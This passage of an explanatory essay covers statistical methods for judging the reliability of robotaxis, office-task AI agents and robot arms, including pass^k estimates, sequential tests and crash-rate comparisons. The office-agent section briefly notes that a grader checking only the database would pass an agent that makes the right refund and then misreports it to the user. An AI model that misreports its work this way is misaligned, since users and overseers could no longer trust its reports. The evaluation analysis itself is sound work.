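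The choice of comparison group strongly affects results for single cities. Waymo's injury-crash rates are similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but it reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix because the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. The benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for judging the effect on today's roads, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo has not calculated a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

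Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not pass their test, which requires that distance without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news article, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another vehicle. The Waymo car may well have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate includes such cases. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

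The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city driving because it includes deaths on freeways and country roads. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its record is therefore strong evidence about serious crashes but weak evidence about deaths. This evidence would have been most useful for deciding whether to remove the human driver, but nearly all of it came afterwards, because Waymo could only collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles by running a driverless taxi service.

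### Minor crashes as a stand-in for severe ones

Because deaths are so rare, assessors often count more frequent events instead. If human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, a fleet with 82 percent fewer injury crashes might be expected to have about 82 percent fewer serious ones.

This assumes that the ratio of serious crashes to all injury crashes is the same for machines as for people. Waymo's 183 injury crashes included three serious ones, or one in 61. The human ratio would have predicted about ten, so estimating serious crashes from injury crashes overstated the risk here. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time.

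It could equally be too optimistic for another system. A person who drives too fast or looks at a phone has more crashes of every kind, so minor and severe human crashes share many causes. A software fault, however, might cause no minor crashes and still kill someone in an unusual situation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Phil Koopman (2025) also objects to relying on net failure rates, because an overall improvement can hide negligent driving or a transfer of risk from one group of people to another. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists address part of this objection, but they would not reveal a fault that has yet to injure anyone.

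A stand-in also has to measure something related to harm. California used to collect reports of disengagements, times when a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution, so a company with cautious test drivers would look worse than one whose drivers waited longer to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped the reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks for reports of system failures that stop a car from driving reliably.

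Simulation is another way to study rare crashes. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, the original crashes all involved human drivers, so the study could not include kinds of crashes that only a driverless car would have.

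### Cruise in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had such a crash. On August 10, 2023, the Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise had reported that in their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and 74 percent fewer with a risk of meaningful injury. City officials had objected to the expansion, mainly because stalled cars kept blocking streets and fire engines.

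On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and began the usual response of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, though the company could still test with a driver. The department considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. It said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and it later recalled the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

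Cruise had driven about five million driverless miles by the time of the crash. In its recall filing, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet with the same fault would have a 61 to 95 percent chance of driving five million miles without such a collision. The earlier record could therefore be accurate about ordinary collisions and still provide almost no evidence about this fault. Five million miles without a death would also be consistent with a death rate 55 times that of human drivers.

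Finding the problem by driving more miles would have been slow and dangerous. A staged test might have found it quickly, such as one that placed a dummy under a car that had just stopped after a collision. As with the reactor tests, this only works if somebody thinks of that kind of accident first.

The dispute over the video raises a separate problem. A regulator who relies on a company's reports lets the company score its own failures, and may have to reconsider the whole record if one report turns out to be incomplete. The 2026 rules at least give the California DMV options short of suspension, such as limiting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions.

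### Adding a prior belief to the miles

A safety case contains evidence that the Poisson formula leaves out, such as engineering analysis and simulation. To use this evidence, Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues have applied a method called conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which few assessors can honestly supply. With the conservative method, an assessor only has to state a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate". The calculation then uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least favourable conclusion.

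Call the assessor's confidence θ, the rate it refers to ε, and the rate to be ruled out p. Suppose the cars drive n miles without a death. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate the belief allows, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the cars are too dangerous but as likely as possible to have survived the test. The probability that the true rate is at most p is then at least

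θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Solving for n gives the distance at which this reaches 95 percent. In the table below, p is the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of p.

| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

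A sceptic needs more miles than the classical 275 million because the method assumes that if the car is worse than a human driver, it is only slightly worse, which is the hardest case to tell from an acceptable car. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident needs about a quarter of the classical distance. The last row is a reason for caution about the method, because an assessor who starts out 95 percent confident needs no road evidence. Nobody has a good procedure for turning a safety case into a number like 90 percent.

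The belief that the death rate is at most ε allows for a rate of zero, which one death rules out. In the worst case, the assessor's full 90 percent confidence was on a rate of zero, so the death eliminates that confidence. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state a minimum rate, such as a hundredth of the human rate. With that minimum and 90 percent prior confidence, one death raises the required distance from 76 million miles to 496 million.

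### After a software update or a move

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would leave too few miles for each version, and it notes that researchers commonly group several versions of a safety technology, such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it does not show that the latest release is safe. Waymo relies on its own tests of each version before release to show that.

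Starting again from zero miles after every update would make road evidence about deaths useless, because no version would last for hundreds of millions of miles. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a new version partial credit for the record of earlier ones. Waymo's three serious crashes imply, at 95 percent confidence, a rate of no more than about 0.03 per million miles. An assessor who is 95 percent sure of that limit, and 95 percent sure that an update has done no harm, can be about 90 percent sure that the new version's rate is at most 0.03. By the formula above, about 4 million miles without a serious crash would then make the assessor 95 percent sure that the new version's rate is below the human rate of 0.21, compared with 14 million miles when starting from zero.

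Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so either distance is feasible for serious crashes. But the new version would carry passengers while building up this record, and the shorter distance relies on the claim that the update did no harm. Evidence for that claim has to come from knowing what changed and from tests that compare the two versions, ideally including situations the old one handled badly.

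Moving to a new city poses the same problem as changing the software, except that the operational profile changes instead. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have none 15 percent of the time. Most of the reason to trust the cars in Atlanta therefore comes from other cities. In the insurers' institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but 4 percent above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The Austin result could be chance, but it could also be an early sign that the safety seen in other cities does not transfer.

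California also gives companies partial credit. To change the operating parameters in an existing permit, the state's DMV requires an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles across the intended domain, half the original figure. Even if a company drove those miles without a crash, they would rule out only crash rates above about one per 8,300 miles.

In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to remove the human specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees as passengers at first. It was also starting to drive a new car model, with a specialist still in the driver's seat. Waymo's earlier miles are probably much more useful as evidence for some of the four cities than for others. Its safety data come from places with little or no snow, so adding more miles in Phoenix will not test how the cars handle a Denver winter.

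A company can also restrict where its cars drive themselves when evidence points to a problem. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no construction-site incidents in Phoenix. Its cars kept driving themselves on ordinary streets.

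## Office-task agents: succeeding once and succeeding every time

A tester can give an office agent exactly the same task twenty times, which isn't possible with a mile of driving. Repeated runs distinguish tasks the agent can't do from tasks it completes only some of the time. A crash rate combines these two causes of failure.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Thinkingbox, an environment built largely at Microsoft. It has 507 tasks at five invented companies: an electronics shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. A typical task is to refund part of an order or give an employee access to a program. A second language model plays the person making the request and holds back some facts until the agent asks for them. The agent gets a policy manual of up to 3,700 words and tools that read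 and change the company's records.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the company's database with the one correct end state. The attempt fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra. The software resets the database before every attempt, so nothing carries over. Each model attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

Checking the database matters because most failures looked like successes. Among nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 81 percent ended normally after the agent had changed something in the records, so a supervisor who checked only for those two things would have passed them. But on 477 of the tasks, the database check doesn't cover what the agent told the user, so an agent that makes the right refund and then misreports it still passes.

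| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, solved nearly every task at least once, more than any other model in the test. The share of tasks it solved on every attempt was less than one in seven. Most of the models ran at a medium reasoning setting, so some might score higher with more reasoning.

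### Two estimates of pass^k

The middle column of results is pass@20 and the last is one estimate of pass^20. Pass@k comes from tests of code generation, where rewarding one success in many attempts makes sense because a programmer can run them all and keep the one that works. Retrying a refund is riskier, since the first attempt may already have paid the wrong customer. In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds.

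For one task with success probability r, and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k and pass^k = r^k.

Nobody knows r, so testers estimate both from a limited number of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in s = 8 of n = 10 attempts, and the tester wants pass^8. There are two common estimates.

- The plug-in estimate puts the observed success rate into the formula: (s/n)^k = 0.8^8, or 17 percent.
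- The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes: C(s, k) / C(n, k) = 1/45, or 2.2 percent. There are 45 ways to choose eight attempts from ten, and only one of them avoids both failures.

The plug-in estimate in effect draws eight attempts from the ten with replacement, so it can count the same success several times. Milletarì and Kundu explain that it is too high on average because the curve r^k bends upwards, so a lucky sample raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The unbiased estimate is correct on average.

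Neither estimate is much use for a single task. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, its true pass^8 is 16.8 percent. Over many sets of ten attempts, the plug-in estimate would average 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and the unbiased estimate would average 16.8 percent with a standard deviation of 30 points. The unbiased estimate jumps from 2.2 percent after eight successes to 20 percent after nine and 100 percent after ten.

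Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this noise but none of the bias, which is a good reason to prefer the unbiased estimate for a whole benchmark. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in version because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes between weak models. They report a plug-in pass^20 of 17.60 percent for Kimi-K3, while the unbiased estimate is 13.4 percent, the share of tasks on which it succeeded all 20 times. Grok-4.3 gets a plug-in score of 0.72 percent, although it didn't solve any task all 20 times.

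### What an average hides

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, yet Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at more than three times as many tasks. If Astra had a 58.31 percent chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about one task in 48,000. It did so on 231 of 507 tasks.

This is because it either always or never solved most of the tasks. It always solved 231, never solved 147, and succeeded about half the time on the other 129. Kimi-K3 always solved 68, never solved 31, and sometimes solved the other 408.

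These two patterns need different kinds of supervision. A company could let Astra work alone on the tasks it always solves and have a person handle the rest. Kimi-K3 has few tasks it always solves, but it would gain more than Astra from retries if someone could check each result before it took effect.

Promoting Astra only on the tasks it does reliably requires recognising them in advance, which is harder. Twenty successes on last month's refund request do not show whether Astra will be as reliable on tomorrow's request. The type of business is only a rough guide. Astra's success rate averaged 72 percent at the shop and 47 percent at the insurer, so it failed more than a quarter of the time even at the shop. The older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 69 percent at the shop and 8 percent at the insurer.

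Some of the 231 perfect records must also be due to luck. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on a task gets 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time. Twenty straight successes give a lower bound of only 86 percent on the success rate, and even that is too high for tasks chosen because their records were perfect.

### More attempts or more tasks

An agent that produces the same report from the same system every month mainly needs repeated tests of that one task, to measure how consistently it does it. The invoice agent mainly needs tests on new tasks, to measure how well it will cope with work it has not seen, because nearly every invoice is new.

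Milletarì and Kundu give a formula that keeps the two apart. Suppose a tester draws M tasks at random and attempts each N times. The variance of the average success rate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average over all such tasks, is

(τ² + q/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the success probability r across tasks, and q is the average of r(1 − r) across tasks, which measures how much the agent's results vary when it repeats a task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding attempts per task shrinks only the q term.

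Treating repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks makes results look far more precise than they are. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but counting the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5.

Milletarì and Kundu leave how to divide a testing budget to future work, but the simplest case follows from their formula. If the budget is B attempts in total, then M = B/N and the variance is (Nτ² + q)/B. This is smallest when N is 1, so the best plan for estimating average performance on new work is to attempt as many different tasks as possible, once each.

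The published averages and standard errors for Thinkingbox imply that τ² is about 0.21 and q about 0.04 for Astra, and that τ² is about 0.12 and q about 0.13 for Kimi-K3. With these values, a budget of 1,000 attempts gives the following standard errors.

| Division of 1,000 attempts | Standard error, GPT-6 Astra | Standard error, Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
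| 200 tasks, 5 times each | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 times each | 6.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 tasks, 100 times each | 14.4 points | 10.8 points |

Repeats waste more of the budget with Astra, because it nearly always gets the same result on the same task.

The calculation changes if new tasks are expensive. Somebody has to write each Thinkingbox task, fill a database for it and work out the correct end state, which surely costs more than running an agent once. If preparing a task costs c times as much as one attempt, the best number of attempts per task is

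N = √(c × q/τ²).

When a task costs as much as 100 attempts, this gives about 4 attempts per task for Astra and 10 or 11 for Kimi-K3.

In a failure-free test, too, the 299 successes that would show 99 percent reliability have to come from 299 different invoices, drawn at random from real work. Entering ten invoices 30 times each could also produce 300 successes, but it would reveal little more about new invoices than entering each of the ten once. If an agent always succeeds on 74 percent of invoices and always fails on the rest, there is a 5 percent chance that the test will draw ten invoices it can enter, and the agent would then succeed on every repeat.

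Trying each task once does not show whether an agent follows Astra's pattern or Kimi-K3's, however, and a company needs to know which before deciding whether to retry failed tasks or send them to a person. A sensible compromise might be to spend most of the budget on single attempts and repeat a small random sample of tasks perhaps ten times each.

### Noise between runs

Many published scores come from a single run through a benchmark. To measure how much such scores vary, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests can grade. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools, and ran each combination ten times at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

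The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the randomness by setting the temperature to zero did not help, and one model's scores still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. At that setting, a model should always choose the most likely next word fragment and so produce the same output every time, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences.

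Small differences between runs grow because everything a model writes depends on what it has already written. In one pair of runs, the output was identical for the first 93 fragments of text. Then one run wrote a plan to search for a piece of code, and the other wrote a plan to check the source code. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

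If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement a tester hopes to detect, the number of runs needed for each agent is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. The median σ was 1.5 points. With that σ, it takes 2 runs of each agent to detect a 5-point improvement, 9 to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

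The same numbers apply to detecting a decline in reliability. A company that runs its test set once before and once after a software update could easily miss a drop of 2 percentage points. For an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month, that drop would mean 200 more failures each month.

Rerunning a benchmark also measures only part of the uncertainty, because the tasks stay the same. One of the agents solved 34.4 percent of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. If each run had used 500 new problems of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the q term, but no number of reruns can measure the τ² term for problems outside the benchmark.

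### Faults, rephrasing and unclear instructions

Repeating a task under identical conditions is the easiest version of the test. In real use, servers fail and customers word the same request in different ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) varied such conditions for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier study found errors in 24 of them.

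Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers had another model write five paraphrases of every instruction. In separate tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. They divided the success rate under each change by the normal success rate, so a score of 1 means the change did not lower the success rate.

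Most models scored close to 1 for tool failures and format changes, whereas ordinary software often breaks when a field is renamed. Scores varied much more when the instructions were rephrased, although the newest models did somewhat better. This variation is a problem for developers, who tend to write test instructions in their own consistent style. A test set with several wordings of each request, preferably from real customers, would cover the operational profile better.

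This study, which covers about two years of model releases, also found that reliability has lagged behind capability. Its overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, so it is not a success rate. The study measures consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts at a task, so an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. This is a reasonable way to separate consistency from ability, but anyone deciding whether to promote an agent needs to know both.

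The good result for tool failures is probably partly due to averaging. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 161 workflow tasks and looked at three attempts per task. Each call to a service had up to a 60 percent chance of returning an error or responding slowly. As faults became more common, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once hardly changed, but the share it solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Even for the most resilient model, Claude Opus 4.6, that share fell from about 71 percent to 56.5 percent.

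These agents could usually work around a fault, but not every time. The two studies used different models and fault rates, so their results don't conflict. An unattended agent needs to recover every time, and the first study's average is a weak guide to whether it will.

Some apparent unreliability comes from the instructions an agent is given. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent all ten times. The researchers then removed possible causes of this inconsistency one by one and counted how many tasks each agent solved in all three attempts.

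Making the models' choices deterministic helped two small models but hurt a third, which fell from 22 to 17 percent. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61 to 56 percent but made almost no difference to Kimi 2.5. Clearer instructions helped every large model tested. GPT-5 rose from 45 to 58 percent, Claude from 61 to 67, and Kimi from 36 to 38.

Letting an agent retry with feedback from a simulated user helped more. Kimi solved 63 percent of tasks in all three runs when the user explained what was wrong, compared with 50 percent when it learned only that it had failed.

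These gains are probably larger than an office could expect. The researchers could see the grading program when they wrote the clearer instructions, and the simulated user also had access to information from the grader. An employee who gives an agent a vague instruction may not have decided what counts as correct. An agent that has to ask someone whenever an instruction is unclear is also not working without supervision, although answering an occasional question takes much less time than approving every action.

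### Longer tasks

An agent that reliably enters one invoice may fail to reconcile a month of them, because a longer job has more steps that can go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

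In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model for such figures, in which the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), and the length that the agent completes with probability p is

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the 50% horizon |
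|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 |
| 90% | about 1/7 |
| 99% | about 1/69 |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 |

Ord's formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from the measured 15. It fits Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, much less well. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, whereas the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. Both of METR's estimates have wide margins of error, but the gap is large.

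Differences between tasks would produce this kind of gap. If some tasks are risky from the first minute and others are nearly safe throughout, the agent will fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones. Its success rate then falls quickly at first and more slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80 percent horizon is further below the 50 percent horizon than it would be under a constant hazard rate.

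Thinkingbox offers a rough check on office work, measuring task length in actions instead of minutes. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 59 percent on the shop's tasks, which take 4.4 actions on average. If every action carried the same risk, the rate should be about 57 percent on the insurer's tasks, which average 4.7 actions, and 35 percent on the hotel chain's, which average 8.8. The actual rates were 33 percent for the insurer and 40 percent for the hotel chain. The insurer's tasks are only slightly longer than the shop's but much harder, so length alone is a poor guide to which office tasks an agent can do unsupervised.

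The choice of statistical model matters most at high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, assuming a constant hazard gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes. METR instead fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. Extending that curve through the same two horizons gives about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and at such short lengths a few ambiguous tasks or grading errors could account for most of the failures. A company that wants 99 percent reliability on four-minute tasks would do better to test the agent on 299 different ones.

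## Robot arms: deciding when to stop testing

Software can reset an office agent's database instantly, but after a robot arm folds a towel, someone has to unfold it and put it back. Researchers therefore usually run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025). When every trial takes a few minutes of someone's time, it is tempting to stop as soon as the results look good.

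### Ten or twenty trials

Most of these robots run a learned policy, a program that turns camera images into movements. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that report tests on a real robot, 19 don't give the number of trials. Where papers give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) looks at 13 papers on vision-language-action models, which are policies that also take written instructions. Most reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals.

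Robotics papers that do report intervals often use the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n trials, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The interval is two-sided, so for ten successes out of ten it starts at 72 percent, slightly below the one-sided bound of 74.

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
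| 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |

An arm that succeeds in eight of ten trials could have a true failure rate anywhere from one half to nearly zero. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the uncertainty interval for every possible result out of ten. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 25 successes in 30 attempts at assembling a gear, with an interval of 66 to 93 percent. *NoTVLA* (2025) notes that its 20-trial robot results have wide intervals, but omits the intervals from its tables to save space.

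Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent over 20 trials may be noise. Detecting a real difference of that size 80 percent of the time, while limiting false alarms to 5 percent, takes about 350 trials of each policy.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) asked researchers to describe test conditions and types of failure, analyse results statistically and use other measures besides the success rate. Abuelsamen notes that their guide sets no minimum number of trials, and himself recommends about 100 real trials to measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points. His proposed test of two policies on three tasks, including unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. Nobody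 has run it yet, but two or three days of work does not seem excessive before letting a robot work alone.

Simulated trials are easier to run, but *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also used ten per task. It recommends at least 100 for conclusions about any single task. Simulated results can also differ greatly from real ones. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

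### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a tester wants to show that an arm succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. Fourteen straight successes would be enough, but the arm fails on the ninth trial. The tester carries on, recalculates the lower bound on the success rate after every trial, and stops as soon as that bound rises above 80 percent.

If the arm's true reliability is exactly 80 percent, each of these checks has at most a 5 percent chance of passing it, but the arm has about a 12 percent chance of passing at least one within 50 trials. If the tester never gave up, the arm would be certain to pass eventually, because the tester keeps going through unlucky stretches and stops at a lucky one. Waiting for ten successes in a row is an extreme form of the same mistake.

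Comparisons between policies have the same problem. Snyder and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good policies and applied Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, after each trial. They wrongly found one policy better more often than the test's 5 percent limit allows. Adding trials to an inconclusive batch and testing again is also p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

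A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance. The other solution is a test that allows for repeated checks.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised such a test, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The tester first chooses a reliability that is too low and one that is good enough, here 80 and 95 percent. They also set an acceptable chance of wrongly passing or wrongly failing the robot, here 5 percent for each.

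1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each trial, multiply the ratio by how much more likely that result is from a 95 percent arm than from an 80 percent arm. A success multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or one quarter.
3. Pass the arm if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. Reject it if the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise run another trial.

After seventeen straight successes the ratio is 18.6, and the eighteenth takes it past 19. A failure divides the ratio by four, which takes about eight more successes to make up. If the first two trials fail, the ratio is 1/16, just above the rejection limit, so a third straight failure makes the test reject the arm.

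| Failures so far | Successes needed to pass | When the latest failure rejects the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 26 | Never |
| 2 | 34 | Never |
| 3 | 42 | Within the first 10 trials |
| 4 | 50 | Within the first 19 trials |

The tester can check the ratio after every trial because the limit caps an 80 percent arm's chance of passing, however long the test runs. Any record that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as likely to come from a 95 percent arm as from an 80 percent one. The 80 percent arm's chance of passing is therefore at most one nineteenth of the 95 percent arm's, and so can't exceed one in 19.

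In this example, the 80 percent arm passes about 4.5 percent of the time, and a verdict takes 23 trials on average. The 95 percent arm passes about 97 percent of the time and takes 31 trials on average. A fixed test with the same error limits needs 50 trials and allows five failures. The 14-trial failure-free test is shorter and also usually rejects the 80 percent arm, but it rejects the 95 percent arm more than half the time. Snyder and colleagues note that Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for two fixed reliabilities, no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average than the sequential test.

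A pass is evidence that the arm is more than 80 percent reliable, but it does not establish that the arm is 95 percent reliable. An arm that succeeds 89 percent of the time passes about half the time, and its test takes about 44 trials on average. A company should therefore set the lower figure at a reliability it could not accept. The success rate when an arm passes is also a poor estimate of its reliability. It tends to be too high because the test stops when results are good, so an arm that passes with 18 successes in 18 trials may still fail one time in 20.

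### Comparing two policies

Robot researchers more often ask whether a new policy beats an old one, which is also what a company needs to know after a software update. Wald's test requires two exact success rates, and here nobody knows either. Snyder and colleagues devised a method called STEP for this case. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5 percent chance of a false claim evenly over them. A computer works out in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping after each pair of trials.

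A test of STEP used a two-armed robot that folds a towel. The new policy succeeded in 92 percent of 50 trials and the old one in 56 percent. Under STEP, the new policy would have counted as better after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, this would have taken 23 trials of each, so a higher maximum adds few trials when the difference is large.

Small differences still take many trials to detect. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded 68 and 76 percent of the time over 100 trials each, and STEP's result was inconclusive. If those were the true rates, the test would have to allow for up to about 500 trials of each policy to show which was better.

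Partial credit can shorten the test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score how much of the task each policy completes, from 0 to 1. They start with an evidence total of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score).

The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the method chooses it from earlier results before each new pair. If the new policy is no better, the total does not grow on average and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better, with that 5 percent as the limit on the false-claim rate. On data from five real-robot tasks that had used 500 trials, STEP would have needed 376 trials and the partial-credit method 286.

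Partial credit is more useful for choosing between policies than for deciding whether to promote one. An arm that always drops the plate after completing 90 percent of the task would score highly without ever succeeding.

### Toyota's 1,800 trials

Those 500 trials came from a Toyota Research Institute study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many tasks at once. The team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then tested whether such a model, with extra training on one task, would beat a policy trained on that task alone.

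The study ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. It also ran more than 47,000 trials in simulation. On the real robots, an evaluator tried every policy from each starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which was running. Before each trial, the evaluator arranged the objects on the table to match a picture laid over the live camera image.

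Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 trials, some from earlier rounds, and found a 2.31 percent discrepancy in the success scores. That hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 50 and 70 percent, but it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to show a failure rate below 1 percent, because scoring errors could outnumber real failures.

Across all tasks, the large models with extra training did better than the single-task policies, and needed three to five times less task-specific data to match them. Without the extra training, they had no consistent advantage. Fifty trials were often too few to show which policy was better on a single task. On five difficult new tasks with real robots, the large model had a clearly higher success rate on two and earned more partial credit on four.

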